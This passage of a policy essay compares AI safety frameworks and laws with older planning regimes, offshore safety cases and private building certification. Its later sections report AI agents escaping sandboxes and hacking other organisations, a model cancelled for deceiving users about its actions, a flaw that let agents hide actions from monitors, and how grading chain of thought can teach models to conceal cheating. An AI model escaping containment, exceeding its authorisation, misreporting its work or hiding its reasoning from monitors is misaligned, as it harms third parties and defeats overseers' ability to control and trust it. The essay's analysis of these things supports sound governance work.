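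The provider is therefore the first judge of adequacy, as it is in California, but in Europe the Commission can also judge it. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had little time to show how strictly it will judge a provider's reasoning, and the code does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

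| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, in measurable terms and with a margin |
| Who decides whether safeguards are adequate | Developer | Developer | Developer; an auditor checks compliance | Developer first, but the Commission can overrule it |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
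| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

The EU regime also covers more kinds of harm. CSIS lists violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage, and these count even if they cause fewer than 50 casualties and less than $1 billion in damage. The regime is still management-based, but it prescribes the stages of the analysis, and an official can reject the result.

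### When a firm plans and when it carries out the plan

A law that requires planning has to influence two decisions. A firm must first decide whether to look for risks seriously, and then, when it knows what the remedy costs, whether to pay for it. Coglianese and Lazer model the two decisions separately, using four quantities:

- *C*, the cost of planning;
- *M*, what the firm gains by carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves;
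- *P₁*, the expected penalty for not planning;
- *P₂*, the expected penalty for planning and then not carrying out the plan.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The firm does not know *M* until it has planned, so it bases its decision to plan on the expected value, E(*M*). It plans if *P₁* is greater than the expected net cost of planning, *C* − E(*M*). Once it knows *M*, it carries out a loss-making plan only if *P₂* is greater than the loss.

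In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm believes planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a change worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan without any law if planning costs less than that. Suppose planning costs $50,000, and a regulator announces that it will force firms to carry out whatever they find. The firm also sees a 10% chance of finding a measure that would help only the public and cost the firm $2 million. Its expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million). Adding the cost of planning brings the expected loss to $150,000, so the firm would no longer plan voluntarily.

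The firm will plan again only if the expected penalty for not planning is more than $150,000, and it will take the costly measure only if the expected penalty for not taking it is more than $2 million. A $3 million fine with a 50% chance of detection is an expected penalty of only $1.5 million, so the firm would risk the fine rather than take the measure.

What a law has to penalise therefore depends on which of the two stages already pays for itself.

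| Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must penalise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Firms that volunteer for an environmental management scheme to reduce waste |
| No | Yes | Not planning | Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Not carrying out the plan | A firm that looks for savings and finds a costly way to pollute less |
| No | No | Both | Contaminated food that nobody can trace to a plant |

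Coglianese and Lazer think the last row is probably the most common. Different parts of a developer's framework belong in different rows. Protecting model weights from theft also protects the company's most valuable property, so the company may need little more than prompting to plan for it. Holding back a finished model mostly protects other people, and the company loses sales every day it waits.

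### A million-dollar fine beside a month's delay

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to delay a model for 30 days to fix a safeguard, and the developer loses 10% of its revenue for those 30 days. The delay costs 0.1 × 30/365, or about 0.82%, of its annual revenue. The first company below is at the bottom of the range that the state laws cover, and the second is an invented large developer.

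| Annual revenue | Cost of the delay | California's maximum fine for one violation | EU maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $4.1 million | $1 million | €15 million |
| $50 billion | $411 million | $1 million | $1.5 billion |

California's maximum fine equals what about a week of the delay would cost the smaller company, and what less than two hours would cost the larger one. Even if the larger company were certain to pay New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation, it would save over $400 million by breaking its promise. The EU fine could deter it, but only if it saw more than a 27% chance of paying the maximum (411/1,500).

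A state could fine a developer for several violations. If a court found that the developer had broken its own safety rules, customers and staff could leave, and the finding could help people who sue later, since SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. An accident could also cost far more than the delay. These risks may well matter more than the fine, but most of them existed before the law, and they depend on someone finding out. The ban on misleading statements and the protection for whistleblowers may therefore do more than the $1 million fine to make a developer keep its promises.

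The state laws' fines look more useful at the planning stage, although that is where the leading developers needed the least persuasion. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, while some companies disclosed too little. A company that has already paid for the tests and the staff can publish a framework at little extra cost, and a fine could persuade one that had not bothered to do so.

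A developer can also change its plan, an option the two-stage model leaves out. California and New York require it to publish the new version with a justification, but they do not require it to be as strict as the old one. The larger company could avoid the $411 million delay by deleting the promise that caused it. Critics and customers might punish it for that, but it would probably not owe a fine if it made the change openly and before releasing the model.

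The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. A firm commitment, such as a delay at a stated test score, creates a risk of being fined, but a commitment to "consider" a delay creates hardly any. Similarly, Coglianese and Lazer expect that when regulators can't assess the planning itself, firms will choose the plans that are cheapest to carry out rather than those that do the most good.

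OpenAI responded to the new laws by publishing a document separate from its Preparedness Framework in May 2026. Such a document can follow the statutory topics in order, which makes it easier for an official to check that nothing is missing. But having two documents makes it unclear which promises are enforceable. If only the legal document counts as OpenAI's "own" framework, breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework carries no fine. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that both documents count.

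### How older planning laws worked

Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act requires factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study where the chemicals go and write a plan for using less, but it doesn't require them to follow the plan. The plans are confidential, so neighbours can't put pressure on a factory that ignores its own. The state hopes that managers who have to study their chemical use will find changes that save money.

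In a 1997 survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of factories reported carrying out at least some of the projects in their plans. Massachusetts reported that firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and credited the law with at least part of the fall. It also reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions, which was better than the national average, but many other New England states also did better than average without a comparable law.

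Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, used data from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants inside and outside those states. Plants under the laws reduced their total releases by more and were more likely to take steps to create less waste. States that passed such laws may also have been tightening other rules, and pounds released are a rough measure of harm. Still, this is better evidence for compulsory planning than the Massachusetts totals, and it contrasts with the voluntary Responsible Care code, whose members did no better than other firms.

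Food safety law is more demanding, since it requires processors to write a hazard plan (HACCP) and follow it. Compliance was poor at first. The Agriculture Department examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 of them, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Three years into the separate programme for fish, most processors' plans still did not meet the rules.

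Infrequent inspections and slow reviews were part of the problem. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time, that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the records. At the Agriculture Department, officials in the two largest inspection offices said it would take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI regulator that slow would be reviewing plans for models that developers had replaced long before.

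Salmonella nevertheless became about 10% to 60% less common than before the rules, depending on the type of meat. The combined incidence of seven foodborne bacterial illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after figures without a comparison group, and Coglianese and Lazer caution that other causes may have contributed. Even an incomplete hazard analysis may make a plant safer, or the department's limits on Salmonella, which it enforced alongside the plans, may have caused much of the improvement.

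Judging from these laws, compulsory planning can help where the remedy is cheap or saves money, but there is less reason to expect it to help where the remedy is costly. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a food processor has little reason to write down a hazard that an inspector is unlikely to spot and that would be expensive to fix. An AI developer is in a similar position when its own researchers suspect that a model can do something dangerous that the standard tests miss. Food regulators could also check whether the plans were working by having a laboratory count the bacteria, and AI regulators have no comparable test.

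### Following a plan that isn't good enough

Suppose a developer's framework requires two employees to test each new model for a day before release, and they do so every time and find nothing. The company has followed its framework and, if it describes the procedure accurately, has probably complied with the state laws too. However, hardly anyone would call the procedure adequate for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

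SB 53 mentions adequacy only as something for the developer to review and describe. An attorney general could act against a developer whose framework omitted one of the ten topics, but would have no obvious violation to allege if the framework covered all ten and its safeguards were weak. Illinois's auditors will have the same difficulty if they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, and a clean audit could make a weak framework look better than it is.

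ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with frontier risks. It argues that when the three leading developers weakened or worked around their own commitments, no outside standard prevented it. In its later blueprint for a federal law, ARI proposes that a regulator set minimum standards for every framework and update them periodically. A developer would have to explain why its tests were sufficient, and the standards could never allow a smaller safety margin than before. Developers could then no longer escape a burdensome promise by deleting it, at least where the regulator's minimum was already stricter than the promise.

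ARI's criticism is accurate for the three American laws but too sweeping for the EU, where providers have a legal duty to mitigate systemic risk, whatever their frameworks contain, and the Commission can decide that a provider has not done enough. The EU has no agreed measure of "enough", so the Commission has to judge each provider's argument on its merits. It needs staff who understand the models well enough to see what the provider has left out. The meat inspectors had a similar power to reject a hazard plan but often lacked the expertise to use it.

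Regulators could also judge whether a plan is adequate before it takes effect. Canada's fish inspectors approve processors' plans in advance, while their American counterparts, who have fewer resources, review them afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that early review is most useful when nobody has clear criteria for a good plan, and most practical when there are few sites. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, where a regulator would have perhaps a dozen frameworks to read, but neither California nor New York requires advance approval. One drawback of requiring it is that an official who has approved a framework may find it awkward to criticise later. Another is that developers revise their tests so often that the approval could soon be out of date.

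### The case for disclosure first

Legislators had a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure. They could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, and the technology was changing too fast for them to prescribe a method. Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules under these two conditions. A minimum standard written in 2025 might have required tests that were outdated by 2026. Published frameworks let researchers compare companies and give later legislatures a starting point. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, supporters saw the law as a first step, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

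Lawmakers also had a political reason for this approach. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, as Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) note in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* A disclosure law that passes does more good than a stricter bill that is vetoed, provided that the disclosures lead to action.

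The information that would best show whether frameworks work will mostly stay private. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records laws in California and New York. California will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from January 2027, and New York from 2028. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to leave out a good deal to keep a company anonymous. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but less of a reason to withhold a count of incidents by type.

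The laws also set no date for moving from disclosure to standards. California's yearly review covers only the law's definitions, not what a framework must contain. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual report, so it could propose minimum standards in 2028, after a year of reading frameworks and incident reports. Congress may act sooner. The Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and wants a light federal law that would override them. If such a law replaced the state rules without setting a standard for an adequate framework, developers would have even less reason to keep a costly promise.

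## Safety cases for offshore platforms and AI training runs

On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Earlier that day, maintenance staff had taken a safety valve off a pump and closed the opening with a metal plate. When another pump broke down, the night shift started the first one, apparently without knowing its valve was missing. Many of the dead had waited in the accommodation block for helicopters that could not land in the smoke.

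Occidental, the company that ran the platform, had a permit system to prevent anyone from starting equipment under repair, but staff did not follow it properly. Government inspectors had visited in June. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, considered their visits too superficial to show whether the platform was safe.

Cullen also criticised the rules that the inspectors enforced. Many were prescriptive standards, which discouraged better designs and fell behind new technology. A company could concentrate on complying with them and overlook hazards they didn't mention. For example, a rule might set the number of fire pumps, but one explosion could disable them all. In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended that operators write safety cases instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry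 in 1965.

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 put the recommendation into law. Each operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risk to people to the lowest level that was "reasonably practicable". In British law, this means a company must take a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator also had to show that its management system was adequate and that it had arranged audits. From November 1995, no platform could operate unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

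### The argument for one valve

In a safety case, the operator makes a claim, gives an argument for it and supplies evidence for each step of the argument. For example, the operator of a hypothetical platform might claim that it has reduced the risk from a gas fire near the compressors as far as is reasonably practicable, and support this main claim with four smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
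|---|---|---|
| Serious leaks are rare | Corrosion and maintenance errors cause most leaks, and the operator controls both | Pipe inspections, repair permits, leak records |
| The gas supply stops quickly | Detectors sense the gas and close a valve on the pipeline | Test results for the detectors and the valve |
| The crew can survive and escape | Without new gas, the fire burns out before it destroys their refuge | Fire simulations, tests of the refuge walls, evacuation drills |
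| Nothing more is reasonably practicable | Further measures would cost far more than the harm they prevent | Cost estimates and risk calculations |

Suppose a serious leak happens once in 50 years and one leak in 20 catches fire, so there is a fire about once in 1,000 years. The valve fails to close one time in 20, so a fire keeps burning, destroys the refuge and kills 40 people about once in 20,000 years. That averages 0.002 deaths a year, or 0.05 over the platform's remaining 25 years.

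A second valve that failed independently of the first would prevent 95% of these deaths, or 0.0475 deaths. If the operator values preventing one death at £2 million, and multiplies that by six because the law favours safety over cost, it should spend up to £570,000 on the valve. It therefore has to fit one that costs £400,000.

The answer changes if the two valves are the same model and tend to jam for the same reason. If the second valve fails in half the cases where the first one does, it prevents only 0.025 deaths, and the limit falls to £300,000. The operator may then leave out the second valve, but should also look for a different type. HSE's engineers would have to examine the argument to notice that the decision depends on how often the valves fail together, because the second valve's test results would be the same in both cases.

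The safety case has an output-based goal, which is to limit the risk to the crew. But no inspector can measure a risk of once in 20,000 years, just as no test can confirm the failure target for aircraft software. Most of the evidence is therefore about inputs, such as maintenance and training, or about the performance of individual parts. This mixture makes the offshore regime a management-based standard. Unlike the American state laws on AI, it has an outside party judge whether a safety case is adequate.

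### Fewer leaks, with several possible causes

Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. The number of larger oil and gas leaks reported also fell by roughly half between the mid-1990s and the late 2000s. Leaks are a useful measure because they are common enough to count and every gas explosion starts with one. But systematic reporting began only in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so there are no comparable figures from before the disaster.

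Several other things changed at about the same time. A 1989 regulation required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, and the industry had spent about £1 billion on safety measures by the time Cullen reported. HSE took over from the Department of Energy in 1991, and new regulations on fire, escape and platform design followed in 1995 and 1996. As with INPO, there is no comparison group, because every British platform needed a safety case. The safety case probably helped operators find hazards, but the leak figures cannot show how much of the improvement it caused.

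Comparing countries does not settle whether safety cases work better than prescriptive rules. The Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in 2010 in American waters, where the rules were mostly prescriptive. A year earlier, the Montara well had blown out off Australia, which required safety cases.

HSE also found that operators with accepted safety cases did not always maintain the equipment those cases relied on. Between 2004 and 2007 it inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, and on many of them the operator had neglected equipment meant to prevent or contain a major accident.

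### A safety case that missed the fire

The crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, showed that the argument in a safety case could be worthless. In September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger had existed in the design for decades, but the Ministry of Defence's recent safety case for the aircraft missed it when it should have identified it.

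Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, reviewed the loss and reported in 2009. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the safety case for the ministry, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had not finished dealing with more than 40% of the hazards, but QinetiQ and the ministry still accepted its work.

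The Nimrod safety case had claims, evidence and an independent adviser, so it would have satisfied a rule that required only these. But nobody working on it seriously tried to find out how the aircraft might catch fire. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", according to Feakins and colleagues.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and written by people who knew and operated the aircraft, not by consultants. He also recommended a stronger, independent regulator for military aircraft, which the ministry set up in 2010. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", because someone trying to prove a system safe tends to collect reassuring evidence, but the ministry did not adopt the new name. Feakins and colleagues point out that a risk case would have replaced the safety case, whereas an influential paper on AI proposed reviewing the two side by side. Reviewing both seems more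 useful, since a second author whose job is to find faults has less reason to overlook them.

### AI agents that escaped during tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Other developers reported similar failures. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report that draws on AFP, describes incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from test environments and sometimes hacked other organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* says that Google also reported misbehaviour.

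OpenAI responded in August by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also restricted what its models could reach, isolated untrusted code more strongly and extended its monitoring. Many jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

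In September another model reached the internet during training, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tried to break out of the rebuilt systems and found flaws for the company to fix. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

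### What different standards would have caught

Tests before release can keep a bad model from customers. In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Zvi quotes the company's head of safety systems on both problems in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached customers. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack, and the testing gave the agents a chance to do harm.

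A capability threshold can apply earlier, as OpenAI's Critical level does, but the company first said in August, after the attack, that a model might have reached that level.

A containment rule is more direct because it can forbid internet access for a model during training. But in September, OpenAI had internet restrictions, and a configuration error let the model get past them. This input-based standard would have prevented the incident if the company's engineers had applied it correctly. A useful rule would therefore also require someone to regularly try to breach the barrier and fix any weaknesses they find.

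Monitoring can limit the damage when containment fails. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour by a model. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors.

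OpenAI tested this system by replaying the records of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so the test doesn't fully show how well it would detect a new one. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

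A rule against breaking into other people's computers would have covered the July attack whatever its cause, but only after it had happened. California's attorney general is now suing OpenAI over what he calls a loss of control, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counts 80 incidents.

A safety case might not have prevented the attack, but it would have required someone to write down, before the test began, why the sandbox would hold against those particular agents. A sceptical reviewer might then have asked who had tried to break the sandbox, but a less sceptical one might have accepted as evidence of safety that no model had done serious damage from inside it before, just as the Nimrod's long record reassured its owners.

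### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases eventually, a goal it calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody can fully predict.

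The developer's argument would have three technical parts: why training is unlikely to make the model misbehave, why the model could not escape if it tried, and how monitors would catch it if it did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the details. Staff and AI agents would check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and the developer would keep records that nobody could alter. It would also measure how often models recognise tests, and stop further work if that rate exceeded a set level. This limit is an output-based standard, though most of the measures are input-based.

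The proposal includes a version of the risk case. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, explains that another member of the team would write a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that undermined the argument would trigger a plan for pausing every affected run.

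These vetoes are stronger than a committee vote, since one worried person can stop a run. But everyone who holds one works for a company that loses money when training stops. British operators also wrote their own safety cases, but they could not start work until HSE had accepted them. OpenAI's outline names no outside body with that power. According to Bu, auditors would get enough access to verify the argument, but that access would not let them stop a run.

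The proposal also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The offshore test of reasonable practicability is vague, but operators must still consider further safety measures, such as another valve, and justify leaving them out. Under the proposal, OpenAI's managers could approve a run without explaining why they had not added another layer of isolation.

Zvi thinks full adoption of the guidelines would be a great improvement, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced model. He wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up. Offshore regulators similarly count gas leaks that never catch fire. Attempts are likely to be more frequent than successful escapes, so counting them would show sooner whether training was making models more dangerous.

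### A rule about graders that only insiders can check

One of OpenAI's guidelines is that the automated graders used in reinforcement learning should not see a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. A model that plans to cheat on a task will sometimes write the plan there, where a monitor can catch it.

Suppose a model writes that it will fake a test result, and then fakes it. If the grader reads the plan and lowers the score, training may teach the model not to fake results, or it may teach the model to fake them without writing the plan down. The second outcome leaves the developer worse off, because the reasoning now looks honest and the monitor can't detect the faking from it. If the grader sees only the finished work, the model gains nothing from disguising its reasoning, so the reasoning is more likely to stay informative.

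This is a prescriptive standard. It requires the developer to leave out a specific step in training, but doesn't specify how informative the model's reasoning must be. An outsider who tests the finished model can't tell whether the developer followed the standard, because a model that states few bad intentions may have few or may have learned to leave them out. Confirming compliance requires access to the training code and the records of what each grader received.

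OpenAI has broken this rule by accident. It disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of recent models during some of their training, and presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems, mostly agreed with the company's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The episode shows that outsiders learn of such a mistake only if the developer looks for it and reports it.

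Employees can also report safety concerns, but they may risk their jobs. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The researchers said they had acted within their duties and urged the company's board to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that the reasoning should stay readable but denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right about the dismissals. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had already acknowledged in early September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

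### Who reviews AI safety cases

Researchers had proposed safety cases for AI well before these incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that they could serve both self-regulation and government regulation, and Britain's AI Security Institute began drafting templates. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers built a safety case based on what models were unable to do. They tested whether models could understand their situation and get around oversight, and argued that a model that failed the tests almost certainly could not do severe harm by scheming. The argument depends on the model having performed as well as it could, which a low score can't establish.

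Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to published safety cases for particular models. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR reviewed the report and accepted its conclusion, but not every step of the reasoning. METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's 2026 reports.

Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the earlier work for starting too late. Aerospace engineers call an aircraft safe because they made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. AI researchers mostly wrote safety cases for the moment of release. They also left gaps in the reasoning. In one template, the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on test results, with no argument to connect the two.

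OpenAI's proposal answers part of this criticism by covering training, but the September guidelines dealt only with reinforcement learning. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to customers. It also said it would train frontier models without live internet access for now. The post says only that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case for any model.

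Outside reviewers METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI named four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will send six people for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

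1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims would make a reasonable outline for a safety case, and they support one another. For example, if the fourth is false, an absence of recorded attempts is much weaker evidence for the third. Apollo can look at training data and intervention records, so it may be able to check a rule such as the one about graders.

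Apollo's access has limits. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reproduced by Head Topics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group. She objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

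The objection matters because the best evidence that a safety case has become a formality is often informal. The Nimrod documents looked finished, but an assessor would have learned more from an engineer who knew how many hazards were still open. The four assessors can ask about such problems, but OpenAI approves many of the people they may question.

OpenAI has also proposed a rule for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, reported on 1 December that developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed level of ability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said what score a model would need to pass. A pass mark would give an outside reviewer something to measure. It would also tempt developers to train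 models to produce reasoning that scores well, which the rule about graders is supposed to prevent.

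## Private certifiers of buildings and of AI developers

OpenAI picked the four organisations that now assess its models from inside the company. Property developers in New Zealand had a similar choice from 1991, when the country let them choose private certifiers to approve new buildings. Tens of thousands of homes later leaked and rotted, and the country stopped relying on private certifiers. Several plans for AI, including two new Californian laws, also depend on private verifiers, which check whether a firm meets a standard, usually under government licence.

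### Results in place of construction rules

In 1986 an official review found that New Zealand's building controls were expensive to comply with and left builders little room to use cheaper methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced them with a code that set out the results buildings had to achieve, as May (2004) explains in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. The structural frame had to last at least 50 years, and most wall cladding at least 15.

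A builder could use a design that the authorities had already accepted, or propose a new one and show that it would achieve the required result. But inspectors can't measure whether a new house's frame will last 50 years, so someone has to predict it from the design, the materials and the quality of the work.

The Act gave this job to local councils and to private certifiers approved by a new national body, the Building Industry Authority. Councils had to accept a private certifier's certificate. Unusually, the Act did not specify any inspections during construction. It let owners choose the certifier and gave them no specific legal protection against defects. The owner during construction was often a developer who meant to sell the house, so the buyers who later had to live with leaks had no say in choosing the certifier.

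### Untested cladding and untreated timber

Many of the houses that failed had smooth, stucco-like cladding fixed directly to the frame. Water got in through cracks and around windows, and without a gap behind the cladding it could not drain or dry out. From the mid-1990s builders could also frame houses with untreated pine, which rots much faster than treated timber when it stays damp. Owners often noticed nothing for years, because the rot was inside the wall.

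The code did not account for this. According to May, an official inquiry found that it did not adequately cover moisture from outside, that there were no approved methods for making walls weathertight, and that the system for certifying products such as cladding was inadequate. Councils and private certifiers could not tell whether an unfamiliar cladding would work and received little guidance from above. Later findings suggested that the private certifiers were poorly trained and that the Authority had not vetted them properly.

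Competition among councils and private certifiers made matters worse. Developers could build where the council was lenient, and some councils were lenient because they wanted development. Developers could then choose between the council and a private certifier. May describes the result as a race to the bottom in approval standards, especially for new designs.

Early reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes leaked. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 did, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

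The firms responsible often could not pay. Several large builders in Auckland went into receivership. Insurers stopped covering certifiers, and many had to close because the law required them to have insurance. Owners therefore sued the councils, which still had money, but the law barred claims more than ten years after the work. From 2011 central government and participating councils each offered to pay a quarter of agreed repair costs, leaving owners to pay the other half.

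### What May blames, and what New Zealand changed

Similar cladding also failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive, so May does not blame the decision to regulate results. He thinks New Zealand's old rules would not have prevented the leaks either, but that under those rules the authorities would very likely have dealt with the leaks before they became a crisis. Vancouver gives some reason to doubt that a crisis would have been avoided, because leaking apartment blocks became a crisis there too and cost billions of dollars.

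May's main diagnosis is more convincing. New Zealand gave builders flexibility without holding anyone properly accountable for the results. May calls this accountability the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation. The government could have checked certifiers and new products more thoroughly, but it wanted to reduce its own role and trusted the market to correct bad practice.

Both inquiries recommended keeping a code based on results. The Building Act 2004 kept the code but abolished the Building Industry Authority and gave its work to a government department. It required anyone who approves building work to be accredited, and in practice councils took over from the private certifiers. It also introduced licences for builders. At about the same time, the government restored the requirement for treated timber, and new guidance called for a drained gap behind the cladding on riskier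 designs. New Zealand thus added input-based standards alongside a code based on results that nobody could measure in time.

### Regulatory markets for AI

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a larger role for private regulators. Government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulator would write detailed rules, design tests and inspect its clients.

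Hadfield and Clark argue that government lacks the expertise to write good technical rules for AI, while a self-regulating industry is not accountable to the public. A private regulator would have a commercial reason to find better methods, because achieving the required result more cheaply would attract more clients. But it could also attract clients by being lenient. As the main safeguard, government would check the private regulators' results and could revoke their licences.

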